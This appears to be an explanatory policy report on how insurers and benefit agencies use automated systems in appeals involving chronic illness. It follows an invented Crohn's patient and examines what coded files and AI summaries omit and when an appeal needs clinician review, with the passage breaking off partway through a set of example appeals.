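# Clinician review of automated decisions on appeals involving chronic illness

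## How an appeal is processed and where automation enters

A health insurer, benefit agency or care programme that refuses a request usually has to decide it again if the person objects. The first decision is called the initial decision, and an appeal is a request for a second one, from either the same body or an outside one. In this report, a refusal is any decision that denies, reduces, delays or ends what someone asked for, which US rules call an "adverse determination". Many of these bodies now use automated systems, meaning software that does part of the work of deciding. In a clinician review, a licensed health professional with the authority to change the result examines the case. Much of the current argument is about when an appeal needs clinician review, and whether the clinician does more than sign off on the existing decision.

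Chronic illness puts particular strain on this arrangement because it leads to repeated requests, each of which may be refused. A chronic condition lasts a year or more and needs continuing care or limits daily activity, so patients may have to request renewals of the same drug, repeat scans, or another year of home help.

### One request, from form to outside review

Ruth, an invented patient, is 41 and has Crohn's disease, a lifelong inflammation of the bowel. For three years a biologic (a drug made in living cells, in her case an antibody against the inflammation) has kept her well. Her insurer approves the drug for twelve months at a time, and this year it refuses to renew the approval. Her plan comes under Maryland law. This example uses Maryland because the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Health Insurance Carrier Appeals and Grievances Process* (2025) describes the state's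 procedure and counts the cases.

The process starts with prior authorization, the insurer's approval that a plan requires before the patient gets care. Ruth's gastroenterologist is the treating clinician, meaning the one who cares for her rather than the one who reviews her case. The gastroenterologist's office sends a form with the diagnosis and dose, recent clinic notes, blood results and perhaps the last colonoscopy report. These go to the insurer or to a pharmacy benefit manager, a company that runs drug coverage for insurers. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes prior authorization from concurrent review, which happens while care is under way, and claims review, in which the insurer decides afterwards whether and how much to pay. Where medical necessity is at issue, all three are often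 called "utilization review".

Medical necessity is the test, set by contract or law, of whether this care is clinically justified for this patient. In practice, a reviewer compares Ruth's papers with the plan's written criteria. The reviewer checks whether she has the diagnosis, whether cheaper drugs failed first, as a "step therapy" rule may require, and whether this drug is working.

The insurer makes the initial decision from those papers, without anyone examining Ruth. Software may approve the renewal at once. Otherwise, a nurse, pharmacist or physician reads the file. If the office forgot to attach the colonoscopy report, the reviewer either asks for it or decides without it. In Maryland, only a physician, or a panel that includes one, may refuse a request on clinical grounds. Kwei notes in *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, a presentation from the state's insurance regulator,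 that this rule long predates the state's law on AI.

Ruth then gets a written notice giving the reason for the refusal, which may be clinical or administrative. A clinical refusal is based on medical necessity, for example when the records do not show that the drug is working. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the Medicaid programme for people on low incomes, lists the usual grounds for an administrative refusal in *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026): the plan does not cover the service, the provider is outside the network, or the request is incomplete. Maryland similarly distinguishes "adverse decisions", which concern medical necessity, from "coverage decisions", which concern the terms of the contract.

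One missing colonoscopy report could lead to a refusal for incompleteness or to a clinical refusal because the file shows no response to treatment. The label affects what further review Ruth can seek, since federal rules on external review do not cover decisions based strictly on contract wording. Insurers give most refusals a label other than clinical. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General cites a KFF analysis of 2023 claims in federal marketplace plans, in which insurers attributed 6 percent of denials to lack of medical necessity, 18 percent to administrative reasons and 34 percent to "other" reasons.

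The next step is the internal appeal, which Maryland calls a grievance. Ruth or her doctor files it, and the insurer decides again based on the original papers and the refusal notice, along with any new evidence, such as the missing report, a record of the earlier drugs that failed, or a letter from the gastroenterologist. The insurer has 30 working days if the patient is still waiting for the care, 45 if she has already had it, and 60 for a coverage decision. Thirty working days is six weeks, which is most of the time between doses of a biologic taken every eight weeks.

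Few people appeal a refusal. In the year to June 2025, Maryland insurers reported 117,519 clinical refusals, 53 percent of them for pharmacy, and patients or their doctors challenged 11 percent of all the refusals. The insurers reversed or modified 56 percent of those challenged. This is the overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which the insurer reverses or modifies the refusal, and it is harder to interpret than it seems.

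If the insurer upholds its refusal, Ruth can ask for external review by a body independent of the insurer. She can skip the internal stage only for a compelling reason. In Maryland, she complains to the state's Insurance Administration, which asks the insurer for a response within five working days. The insurer then normally has seven working days to send the medical and claims information and the contract, and to uphold, reverse or modify its refusal. A dispute about medical judgment can go on to an independent review organisation. The outside reviewer therefore starts from a file built by the insurer and the treating clinician, including its gaps. Ruth's route would differ if her employer funded its own plan, as most Americans with insurance through work have, because state insurance law mostly does not apply to those plans. Federal rules would still entitle her to an external review.

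Disability benefits and care assessments work differently. To qualify for US Social Security disability benefits, Ruth would need to have an illness that stops her from doing substantial work and has lasted, or will last, at least a year. An examiner at a state agency, usually with a medical consultant, makes the initial decision from medical records and forms about her work history and daily life. After one reconsideration on paper, the appeal goes to an administrative law judge, who is a lawyer and can question her in person. In a care assessment, an assessor (often a nurse or social worker) scores how much help someone needs with washing, dressing or eating, and a formula may turn the scores into weekly hours of care. Someone who appeals is then disputing a score or the formula, and there may be no request from a treating clinician to consider. The categories overlap because long-term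 care is among the Medicaid services that commonly need prior authorization.

### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of automation follows fixed if-then rules. In Ruth's case, a rule might grant approval if the diagnosis is Crohn's disease, the last approval was for the same drug and dose, and a note from the past year records a response. Anyone who can see the rule can check whether the insurer applied it properly.

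Predictive systems find patterns in past cases and use them to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a request meets the criteria. A reviewer cannot check this estimate the way she can check a rule, and it reflects any flaws in the past decisions. Generative AI, the newest kind of system, includes language models, which can read and write free text, for example to extract facts from a clinic letter or draft a reply.

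Commercial products combine these kinds of automation. In a survey by US insurance regulators, one insurer described a system from the vendor Cohere. The system first turns faxed papers into digital text and divides the text into blocks by subject. It then extracts items such as clinical indications, applies approval rules to them, and shows them to a human reviewer. A predictive component compares the patient's case with earlier requests that clinicians decided, estimates the probability that the request meets medical necessity, and approves it if the probability exceeds a set threshold.

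### Five jobs

What a system does to a patient depends less on its kind than on the job the insurer gives it.

| Job | With Ruth's renewal | If the software gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Renews the drug with no person involved | The insurer pays for a drug she does not need, or a person has to read the file after all |
| Sort | Sends the file to a pharmacist, or marks it incomplete | She waits, or the wrong person reads it |
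| Summarise | Cuts eighty pages of notes to one | The reviewer may never learn that two earlier drugs failed |
| Recommend | Flags the criteria as unmet | The reviewer may agree without checking |
| Refuse | Issues the refusal | She loses the drug unless she appeals |

Insurers and agencies talk most readily about using automation to approve and sort requests. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed described it mainly as a way to speed up approvals and route the remaining requests to someone with the right expertise. Those that used automation for decisions said their tools only approve or refer, except for one state whose system refuses requests on administrative grounds, such as incompleteness, and tells the provider to resubmit. An escalation criterion is a rule that moves a case from software or clerks to a clinician. In an approve-or-refer design, the criterion is that the software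 did not approve the case.

Now take the Cohere-style probability and suppose Ruth's request scores low. In the design above nothing much happens to her: the software does not approve, and a clinician reads the file as one would have done anyway. If the insurer prints the same score at the top of the clinician's screen, it has become a recommendation to refuse. If a low score triggers the letter, it is the refusal. The model, the data and the error rate are identical in all three cases. (Even the first is not perfectly neutral, since a reviewer who knows that software clears the easy requests may read every referred file as a doubtful one.)

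Summarizing is the task most easily mistaken for clerical work. In the Stanford policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) worry that software that assembles the evidence may give medical reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that no AI tool has curated the file or recommended refusal when a professional assesses a complex request. Their underlying concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. This bias makes it harder for reviewers to override the automated result, or replace it with a different one, because a reviewer who has seen only the summary has little evidence to support a different result.

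### How widely insurers use these tools

The best count of health insurers using AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators work together. Sixteen states questioned large health insurers, with answers due in January 2025. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, reports that 78 of the 93 participating companies (84 percent) used AI for some purpose. Mello and colleagues put the survey's figures at 37 percent for prior authorization, 44 percent for deciding claims and 56 percent for utilization management in a broad sense.

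The headline figure is a poor guide to how any particular request was handled, because "some purpose" includes marketing and fraud detection. The survey also left out scorecards that run on fixed rules. Every state and plan that answered MACPAC's questions used some automation, most often of that kind.

Of the 76 companies that sold individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 had it in production. Nine were using, planning or exploring AI for denial, and four had it in production. The report's summary gives the share of companies that "use" AI to deny requests as 12 percent, but that includes five companies still at the research stage.

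In answer to another question, 84 companies reported what share of their models ran with no human intervention and what share suggested an answer to a human who then decided. Fifty-four said none of their models ran without human intervention, and only three put that share above 5 percent, but 57 had at least some models that suggested an answer. The figures cover models for every sort of business task, and one respondent complained that the question was badly worded, so they are not a precise measure of how refusals are made. They are consistent with MACPAC's interviews, in which software seldom refuses outright, which suggests that software that recommends a decision deserves at least as much scrutiny as software that makes one.

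This evidence is nearly two years old, and prior authorization was then the least developed use. The regulators' summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), ranks it last of ten business areas, with 29 percent in production against 62 percent for claims. The 29 percent appears to be 18 of the 62 companies that had AI for prior authorization or planned it. Another 16 expected to have it within a year, so today's figure is very probably higher. KFF was still relying on the same survey in May 2026. Maryland may offer a better source, because its data would count decisions rather than companies. Since October 2025, insurers there have had to identify whether AI, an algorithm or other software played a part in each refusal they report, as announced in *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (Maryland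 Insurance Administration, 2025).

### Automation at the appeal stage

Evidence about appeals is thin. MACPAC left them out of its study, though some states mentioned generative AI that summarises clinical reviewers' notes when staff respond to an appeal. One insurer in the commissioners' survey forbids its contractors to use AI for any function that results in a denial, including appeals, without review by a qualified clinician, which shows that the company considered such use possible. In 2024 the Maryland General Assembly ordered a study of whether and how insurers use AI in the appeals process, or plan to.

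The other likely use of automation is predicting the outcome of appeals. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) presents a research collection of legal and medical texts with prototype models for judging appeals, and proposes that later versions could help regulators sort their caseloads by whether an appeal merits reversal. Vendors offer doctors similar tools for identifying the denials most worth appealing. Mello and colleagues point out that such a tool may learn from the insurer's past behavior. If Ruth's insurer has habitually rejected appeals like hers, rightly or not, a tool trained on those decisions will rate her appeal as not worth filing.

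Patients already use AI openly in appeals, including through commercial services. Language models can draft an appeal letter from the medical record, the plan documents and clinical guidelines. Fight Health Insurance, a company that began in 2023, does this free for patients and charges medical practices for a professional version, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Power to the Patients*. By November 2026, TIME had published advice for general readers in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026). An insurer's reviewer may therefore read an AI-generated summary of an AI-written letter. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on the related task of requesting approval and found their drafts clinically strong but short on administrative detail.

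## What automated processing omits about chronic illness

Ruth's gastroenterologist knows which drugs she took before this one and why she stopped them, but the insurer's reviewer knows only what reaches the file. Every step between the clinic and the decision removes information. A billing clerk reduces a visit to a diagnosis code. A form allows only yes or no when the accurate answer is "most weeks". A search of the record covers only the past year, or misses an entry because the doctor used a brand name. A language model may then shorten what remains to a page.

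Automated processing loses the most information when it relies on structured codes. According to *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, these codes make up only a small proportion of a health record, while the free text can run to thousands of words, and search functions can miss relevant entries in it. Predictive models also lose information. They learn from past files, so a fact that those files seldom recorded cannot influence the estimate.

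### Good days, bad days and decline

A form that treats ability as constant can't accurately describe an illness that comes and goes. Suppose a benefit form asks whether a woman with multiple sclerosis (MS, in which the immune system damages the nerves) can walk 50 metres. She can on Monday, but on Thursday she can't reach the bathroom without help. If she ticks "yes", the agency will conclude that she doesn't need help, but ticking "no" would contradict the clinic note her neurologist wrote on a Monday.

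Prediction software often discards the order of events as well. *PaReGTA* (2026), a paper on migraine records, reports that many practical systems collapse a patient's visits into unordered summaries. A simple count of relapses, for example, is the same for a patient who had four in 2023 and none since as for a patient who had four this year.

The UK has an explicit rule for fluctuating conditions in Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs. For each of several everyday activities, such as cooking and walking, a health professional chooses a "descriptor", a statement of ability that may carry points. DWP's *PIP assessment guide part 2* (2024) requires the assessor to consider a whole year, roughly three months before the assessment and nine months after it. A descriptor that carries points applies if it is true, at some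 stage of the day, on more than half of the days. If no single descriptor passes that threshold but several together do, the assessor chooses the one that fits the most days. In the guide's example, descriptor B fits 40 percent of days and descriptor C fits 30 percent, so the assessor chooses B. Software that tested each descriptor separately against the 50 percent threshold would award no points in this case.

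Under the majority rule, someone who cannot cook on 146 days of the year but cooks normally on the other 219 scores nothing for cooking, however bad those 146 days are.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) sets no such threshold. It relies on rulings that bind its own staff. SSA's *Social Security Ruling, SSR 12-2p* (2012), on fibromyalgia, tells adjudicators to consider a record covering a long period whenever possible, because a person may have "bad days and good days". If SSA pays for an independent examination, the examiner should have that history too, since symptoms may be absent on the day. (The agency may still rely on the examiner's report without it, if it judges the report to be the best evidence in the case.)

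SSA's *SSR 16-3p* (2016), which covers symptoms of every kind, accepts that statements a person makes at different times may conflict without being inaccurate, because symptoms vary and may worsen or improve. Software that looks for contradictions can easily find a conflict between a claimant's March and June forms, but the adjudicator still has to ask whether her illness changed in between.

A file that holds only the latest value doesn't show how fast a patient is declining. A kidney function reading of 45 is much worse news for a patient who was at 70 last spring than for one who has stayed at 45 for ten years. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), which describes a system for summarising structured health records, leaves better handling of trends to future work, including dated comparisons of recent and earlier results for kidney function, blood sugar and weight. Without trends, a claimant can be wrongly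 refused as "not severe enough yet", or awarded care hours that are already too few when the care starts, a problem that also arises with motor neurone disease in Australia's aged care assessment tool. Both benefit systems require some forecasting. PIP assessors look nine months ahead, and when an illness such as chronic fatigue syndrome began less than a year before the decision, SSA adjudicators must project how severe it will be at twelve months.

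### Stable because of the treatment

A patient who is doing well on treatment has a file full of normal results, which an insurer may read as proof that she no longer needs the treatment. The equivalent mistake in rehabilitation is to stop therapy because the patient has stopped improving, even if the therapy keeps her from getting worse.

Medicare, the US programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, bases cover for skilled nursing and skilled therapy on whether the patient needs skilled care, not on her potential to improve. Care that maintains her condition or slows its decline can qualify. This rule comes from *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, a class action settled in January 2013, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, restates it in *Jimmo Settlement*. The rule applies in nursing facilities, home health care and outpatient therapy. The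 federal health department, HHS (2014), told reviewers that no "Improvement Standard" applies to maintenance claims that require skilled care.

CMS describes this as longstanding policy that some providers and adjudicators had misunderstood. The misunderstanding persisted, and four years after the settlement a federal judge ordered CMS to publicly disavow the improvement standard and train adjudicators, according to the American Physical Therapy Association's *Judge Lays Out What CMS Must Do to Correct Jimmo Education Failings* (2017).

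To apply the rule, a reviewer asks whether this patient's care requires the skills of a nurse or therapist to be safe and effective. For example, a man with MS has fallen twice, and his legs stiffen unpredictably. If a physiotherapist has to adjust his stretching programme as the stiffness changes, Medicare can cover the sessions even though he will never walk better than he does now. If he needs only a daily walk that his wife can safely supervise, Medicare will not cover them. His diagnosis and outlook are the same in both cases. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding Jimmo Settlement Agreement* therefore requires an individual assessment, which a predicted length of stay from a tool such as nH Predict cannot replace. CMS also says that a patient does not have to decline before Medicare will pay.

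The wording of clinic notes often causes problems for these claims. CMS gives "patient remains stable" as an example of a phrase too vague to establish coverage, and it wants evidence of why the patient needs skilled care to remain stable. CMS does not require particular wording, and reviewers must consider all the clinical evidence in the file. Software that searches notes for "progress" or "plateau" and scores claims by those words would bring back the improvement test that CMS disavowed.

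*Jimmo* also binds Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. It leaves other limits in place, such as the 100-day limit on nursing facility care per benefit period. It does not govern a commercial insurer's renewal of a drug, so Ruth cannot rely on it. Its reasoning still applies to her case, because normal results during treatment are weak evidence of what would happen without it. A reviewer learns more from her condition before she started the drug, or during any period when she missed doses.

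### Old treatments and other illnesses

An insurer's own claims data begin on the day the patient joined. A drug that failed six years ago under another employer's plan does not appear in them, so under a step therapy rule the insurer tells the patient to try it again. Even where the old claims are available, they show only that she collected a prescription for six weeks. They don't show whether she stopped because the drug failed, because it harmed her, or because she gave up on it.

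Benefit agencies instead narrow the search by date. SSA generally requests medical evidence for the twelve months before the application. It goes further back if it has reason to believe that earlier evidence matters, which in practice depends on the claimant or her doctor mentioning the earlier treatment.

Automated processing omits a patient's other illnesses because a request usually ties one service to one diagnosis, and the insurer then applies the criteria for that diagnosis. A patient may need to avoid steroids because of her diabetes, but a form about her bowel disease may have no question about diabetes. In a disability claim, the combined effect of a person's illnesses is lost. Moderate arthritis, moderate depression and poor sleep might each leave a person able to work but together make work impossible. SSA therefore requires adjudicators to consider the combined effects of all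 of a person's established impairments, including those that are "not severe" by themselves, when they assess what she can still do.

A problem list, the running list of diagnoses in a health record, could fill some of these gaps, but it may be out of date. *EHRSummarizer* names outdated problem lists, duplicate medication records and conflicting observations among the difficult cases for future testing. Someone has to establish which of the listed conditions the patient still has and which are relevant to the request.

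### Daily function and help at home

Diagnosis codes record what illness someone has, but very little about whether she can wash her hair. PIP assessors have to ask how a person does something as well as whether she can do it. A descriptor applies only if she can complete the activity safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as she reasonably needs to, and in no more than twice the longest time a non-disabled person would normally take.

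DWP's guide gives the example of a Mr Y, who walks 60 metres with a stick at a slightly slow pace. He can push on to 100 metres, but for a few hours afterwards he can take only a few steps without severe hip pain. On a form, the answer to whether he can walk 50 metres would be "yes". The assessor should instead choose the descriptor for someone who can move between 1 and 20 metres, since that is all he can do repeatedly. Similarly, a person who makes breakfast and is then too exhausted to make lunch does not meet the test for preparing food. Under the *PIP assessment guide part 3* (2023), DWP's auditors check that assessors have applied these reliability criteria.

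SSA adjudicators consider similar matters under seven factors: daily activities, the location and intensity of symptoms, what triggers them, the effects and side effects of medication, other treatment, home measures such as lying flat or standing up every hour, and anything else that limits function. Much of this evidence never enters a medical record. SSA accepts it from relatives, neighbours and past employers, and also considers observations by its own interviewers.

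Health records often lack information about social support, which Mello and colleagues give as one reason why insurers' tools make inaccurate predictions. A model may recommend discharging a woman who lives alone from a nursing facility, based on patients who had someone at home. In a care assessment, the missing information may instead be that someone is helping. If a daughter does the cooking, her mother may seem to manage well, and the agency may cut her hours of care just as the daughter takes a job elsewhere.

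The rules differ on how much the household should matter. PIP assessors consider the underlying need, so a person can score points for needing help that nobody gives her. CMS refuses skilled cover for a task that an untrained person could do safely and effectively. A reviewer therefore needs to know what each task demands and who does it now, and should keep the two separate.

### Illnesses without a confirming test

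ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis, or chronic fatigue syndrome) causes lasting exhaustion that rest does little to relieve, and exertion often makes the patient worse for more than a day. Fibromyalgia causes widespread pain, usually with fatigue and poor sleep. No laboratory test confirms either condition. A system that takes in test results as structured data will have many normal results and few abnormal ones for such a patient, so it is likely to issue a refusal for "no objective evidence".

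SSA's ruling on ME/CFS, *Evaluating Claims Involving Chronic Fatigue Syndrome (CFS)* (2025), describes normal results on standard tests as characteristic of many people with the illness. Adjudicators must not rely on those results to the exclusion of the other clinical evidence. For fibromyalgia, normal results support the claim, because the diagnosis requires evidence that the doctor excluded other disorders, and that evidence consists largely of negative tests. SSA's fibromyalgia ruling offers two ways to establish the diagnosis, and both require this evidence along with widespread pain that has lasted at least three months. One also requires tenderness at 11 or more of 18 points on the body, and the other requires six or more recurring symptoms or associated conditions.

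A patient's word alone is still not enough, since the law requires medical signs or laboratory findings. For ME/CFS, SSA accepts signs such as tender or swollen lymph nodes and persistent muscle tenderness, if a clinician documents them over at least six consecutive months. Doctors find these signs by physical examination and usually record them in free text, so a search of the laboratory fields will miss them.

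The adjudicator then works in two steps. In the first, the adjudicator considers only whether the person has an established condition that could reasonably produce her symptoms, and leaves aside whether test results support the severity she describes. In SSA's example, someone with extreme pain passes this step even though a knee x-ray shows only mild changes. In the second step, the adjudicator uses the whole record to weigh how strong and persistent the symptoms are. SSA does not let adjudicators disregard a person's account solely because objective evidence doesn't match it. But objective evidence still counts. If someone reports that pain has limited her to a few minutes of standing or walking a day for a year, the adjudicator may expect some muscle wasting.

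Software that follows these rulings literally can still make mistakes. Both texts still name a licensed physician as the only source of evidence that can establish the condition. But SSA's *Evaluation of Fibromyalgia (FM) SSR 12-2p* (2025) notes that, for claims filed since March 27, 2017, the agency also accepts this evidence from nurse practitioners and physician assistants within the scope of their licences. A rule coded from the original ruling would reject a diagnosis that the agency now accepts.

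### What language models leave out

When doctors check machine summaries of health records, they report missing facts more often than invented ones, though the size of the gap varies between studies. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten physicians at UC San Diego who tried a summarising tool inside the hospital's record system and commented on 147 summaries. Seventy-one comments were positive, 46 reported missing information, and five reported false or invented statements. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it. Another doctor complained that a colonoscopy patient's summary included too much, listing bunions and chicken pox.

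These figures count only what doctors chose to mention, so they don't show the true error rate. They probably understate omissions, because a reader can spot a false statement on the page but has to open the record to find a missing fact. The tool also ran on the original 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments), which in one case left room for just two notes. Current models accept far more text, so that cause of omission should now be rare. The omission in the transplant case had a different cause, because the model had the note and still left the fact out.

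Omission rates vary widely across other evaluations, partly because they count different things. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits and found that 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries omitted something clinically relevant, while 42 percent contained hallucinations, or invented statements. On average, the errors had a low potential for harm. Kahl and colleagues also cite work by Asgari and colleagues on 450 clinical notes, which found an omission rate of 3.45 percent and a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent. That lower omission rate appears to be a share of single statements rather than whole summaries.

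*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, describes a detector for omissions in machine-written summaries of hospital stays. The researchers trained it on 5,000 admissions to recognise which sentences in the notes doctors carry over into their own summaries. For a new patient, it ranks the sentences by importance, and a language model checks whether the machine summary covers the top hundred. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. For each stay, two clinicians reviewed the highest-ranked suspected omissions, ten from the detector and ten from a rival method that used a language model for both ranking and checking, without knowing which method had produced each. At least one clinician confirmed a mean of 5.64 of the detector's ten suggestions per summary as clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 2.84. They agreed on at least one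 in 24 of the 25 summaries.

The gap between 5.64 and 2.84 means that when one clinician considered an omission serious, the other disagreed about half the time. The test also included no decoys, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have called any sentence an omission. On the other hand, the 5.64 figure covers only the detector's top ten candidates per stay, so it leaves out anything the detector missed or ranked lower.

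None of these studies tested an insurer's summaries or a current model, and rates may well have fallen since. But a hospital stay in the Stanford data averaged about 580 sentences, and a chronic illness file can cover ten years. What counts as important also changes with the question. A detector trained on hospital summaries may rate a drug trial from six years ago as unimportant, even when the appeal depends on it. Screening costs 3 to 13 cents and takes under 20 seconds per summary, so an insurer could afford to train a detector on what past appeals depended on.

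Appeal reviewers are badly placed to notice gaps in a summary. A doctor who has just treated the patient can compare the summary with her memory of the visit. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* points out that a summary of years of records is often a clinician's first exposure to an unfamiliar patient, which makes errors hard to recognise. Linking each sentence to its source helps the reader confirm what the summary contains, but doesn't reveal what it omits. To find omissions, the reader needs a list of what the summary should include. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) took this approach with heart failure in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, using disease-specific "summary bundles" to guide the model towards the relevant information.

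Models do much better when someone has already assembled the history. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, from March 2026, three models each wrote letters for 45 invented cases in five specialties, 135 letters in all. The models averaged between 11.69 and 11.98 on a 12-point scale for clinical content and structure. Every letter earned full marks for documenting earlier treatments, but the prompt had supplied the full clinical history, including each previous drug with its dose, duration and outcome. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can present a complete history, but it did not test whether a model can find one in a disorderly record.

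The letters had large administrative gaps, some of which matter especially for long illnesses. Only 12 of the 135 letters specified how long the approval should last, and 19 included a plan for follow-up. A patient whose letter gives no duration may get three months of a drug she will need for life. Billing codes were missing from all of GPT-4o's letters and from about half of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study scored letters against a rubric and did not submit them to insurers, so it does not show how many refusals such gaps would cause.

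### Ruth's file, coded and complete

Suppose Ruth's insurer refuses the renewal because her records don't show that she has active disease or that a cheaper drug has failed. The left-hand column below lists what the insurer's software extracted.

| Coded file | Likely reading | Full history | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code K50.90: Crohn's disease, unspecified, without complications | Mild disease | Four years ago a blockage led to surgery, and she lost 30 cm of small bowel | Another flare could cost her more bowel |
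| No claims for azathioprine or methotrexate | Step therapy unmet | She took both under a former employer's plan. Azathioprine inflamed her pancreas, and methotrexate failed after seven months | Step therapy met, and azathioprine is unsafe to repeat |
| Normal blood and stool tests, no emergency visits | No active disease | The normal results all date from her time on the biologic. When a late renewal delayed one dose by five weeks, a stool marker of inflammation rose from 60 to 900 | Her stability appears to depend on the drug |
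| Last clinic note: "stable, continue" | No evidence of response | Colonoscopy found deep ulcers before the drug and a healed bowel lining two years into treatment | Response documented |
| One diagnosis on the form | Steroids available if she relapses | Repeated steroid courses have thinned her bones | Steroids are a poor fallback |

Every entry in the coded file is accurate, and the refusal follows reasonably from it. A reviewer who saw only that file would probably uphold the refusal. But both stated reasons fail once the full history is considered. The patient has already tried the cheaper drugs, and her disease is inactive because the treatment is working.

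A careful reviewer would still question whether the late dose raised the stool marker, because an infection can also raise it. She would look for a test that ruled out infection and for a fall in the marker once treatment resumed. The same history would not win every appeal. If the insurer had asked Ruth to switch to a biosimilar, a near-copy of the same antibody from another manufacturer, her trouble with azathioprine would be irrelevant.

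### What better data exchange can restore

Some of these losses occur because record systems aren't connected. A standard called FHIR lets record systems and insurers exchange health data in a common structure, and a 2024 CMS rule requires the insurers it covers to support electronic prior authorization through FHIR. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* notes that most of the details missing from its letters already exist in other systems, with billing codes in the practice's software and approval periods in the insurer's drug lists. A connected system could fill them in. For Ruth, exchange could also bring over the colonoscopy reports, the dated series of stool tests and the prescriptions from her former plan, if the old insurer or clinic still holds them and somebody requests them.

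Record exchange would be less useful for explaining why she stopped azathioprine. One system may list a prescription that ended after six weeks and another a hospital admission for pancreatitis, while only a gastroenterologist's letter connects the two. Exchange also carries over errors, including the outdated problem lists and duplicate prescriptions described as problems in *EHRSummarizer*. It cannot supply information that nobody wrote down, so someone has to ask the patient, for example, how many days last month she could dress herself or whether her sister still comes on Tuesdays.

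More data also makes the file longer, which gives the insurer more reason to use a summary. Without a list of required facts, the summarising model may leave out the same facts that record requests missed before data exchange improved.

### Facts the file must contain

Before anyone decides an appeal about a chronic illness, the file should contain each of the following facts with its date and source, or a note saying that someone looked for it and why it is missing or does not apply. A gap can also trigger referral to a clinician.

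- **The request:** the exact service, dose or hours, the billing code, how long the approval should last, and the plan for follow-up.
- **The reason for refusal:** the criterion that the insurer or agency applied, in full, and the evidence it found lacking.
- **Diagnoses:** all current conditions, including those outside the request, with who diagnosed them and when.
- **Evidence where no test exists:** examination findings over time, and the results that ruled out other illnesses.
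- **Pattern over a year:** how often flares come, how long they last, and on what share of days symptoms limit the person.
- **Direction:** at least two dated measurements of whatever tracks the disease, and the treating clinician's forecast.
- **Earlier treatments under any insurer:** dose, duration, result and the reason for stopping.
- **Current treatment:** the patient's condition before it began and her response since.
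- **Interruptions:** what happened when she missed, delayed or reduced the treatment, or what her clinician expects would happen.
- **Interactions:** how her other conditions and medicines limit the alternatives, or add to her disability.
- **Daily function:** what she can do safely, well enough, as often as she needs to and in a reasonable time, and how she is afterwards.
- **Support:** who helps her now, with what and for how long, and which tasks need a trained person.
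- **Her own account:** what she reports, what someone who knows her reports, and an explanation of any conflict with the clinical notes.
- **Unread material:** which records the reviewer saw only in summary, and which nobody obtained.

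## Whether an appeal needs a clinician

Whether an appeal needs a clinician depends on what would have to be true for the appeal to succeed, and who is competent to judge that. This test is a better guide than the label on the refusal letter, because the body that refused chose the label. The test sorts appeals into five kinds.

| The appeal turns on | Example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing paper | The colonoscopy report never arrived | A clerk or software, once it arrives |
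| A contract exclusion | The plan covers hearing aids for nobody | Someone who can read the contract |
| A rule applied to agreed facts | The rule asks for two failed drugs, and both sides accept that two failed | Software or a trained clerk |
| A judgement about this patient's illness | Would she relapse without the drug? | A clinician who knows the disease |
| A judgement about function | Can she wash safely on most days? | A clinician who assesses function, often a nurse or occupational therapist |

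One appeal can raise several of these questions. When Ruth's missing colonoscopy report arrives, somebody still has to decide what a healed bowel lining means for her renewal. Contract exclusions can also involve medical judgment. If a plan excludes cosmetic surgery, someone has to find out how much a drooping eyelid blocks the patient's sight before deciding whether an operation on it is cosmetic.

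### Four appeals

Suppose a clinic enters the billing code for irritable bowel syndrome instead of Crohn's disease, and software denies coverage for a biologic that the plan covers only for Crohn's. If the diagnosis is Crohn's throughout the notes, a clerk can confirm the error, the clinic can correct the code, and the software can run the rule again. Having a physician review the appeal would only add days. If instead the biopsies can't distinguish Crohn's from ulcerative colitis, a related bowel disease, and the clinic picked a code because the form required one, correcting the code won't help. The appeal then depends on how to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

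In the second case, an insurer requires a patient to try a cheaper drug, methotrexate, before it will pay for a biologic. If an old clinic letter documents that she has already taken methotrexate and it failed, software can apply the rule and approve the biologic. The appeal needs a clinician if she has a reason to avoid methotrexate, such as wanting to become pregnant, since it can harm a foetus. It also needs one if the two sides disagree about what counts as failure. Azathioprine, for example, can take months to work, so a patient who stopped after six weeks because she felt no better has only weak evidence that it failed. She has strong evidence if she stopped because it inflamed her pancreas.

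In the third case, Ruth's renewal, software can approve the request by applying a simple renewal rule. If the insurer wants to refuse it because she is well, a clinician has to predict what would happen without the drug, because no rule supplies that prediction.

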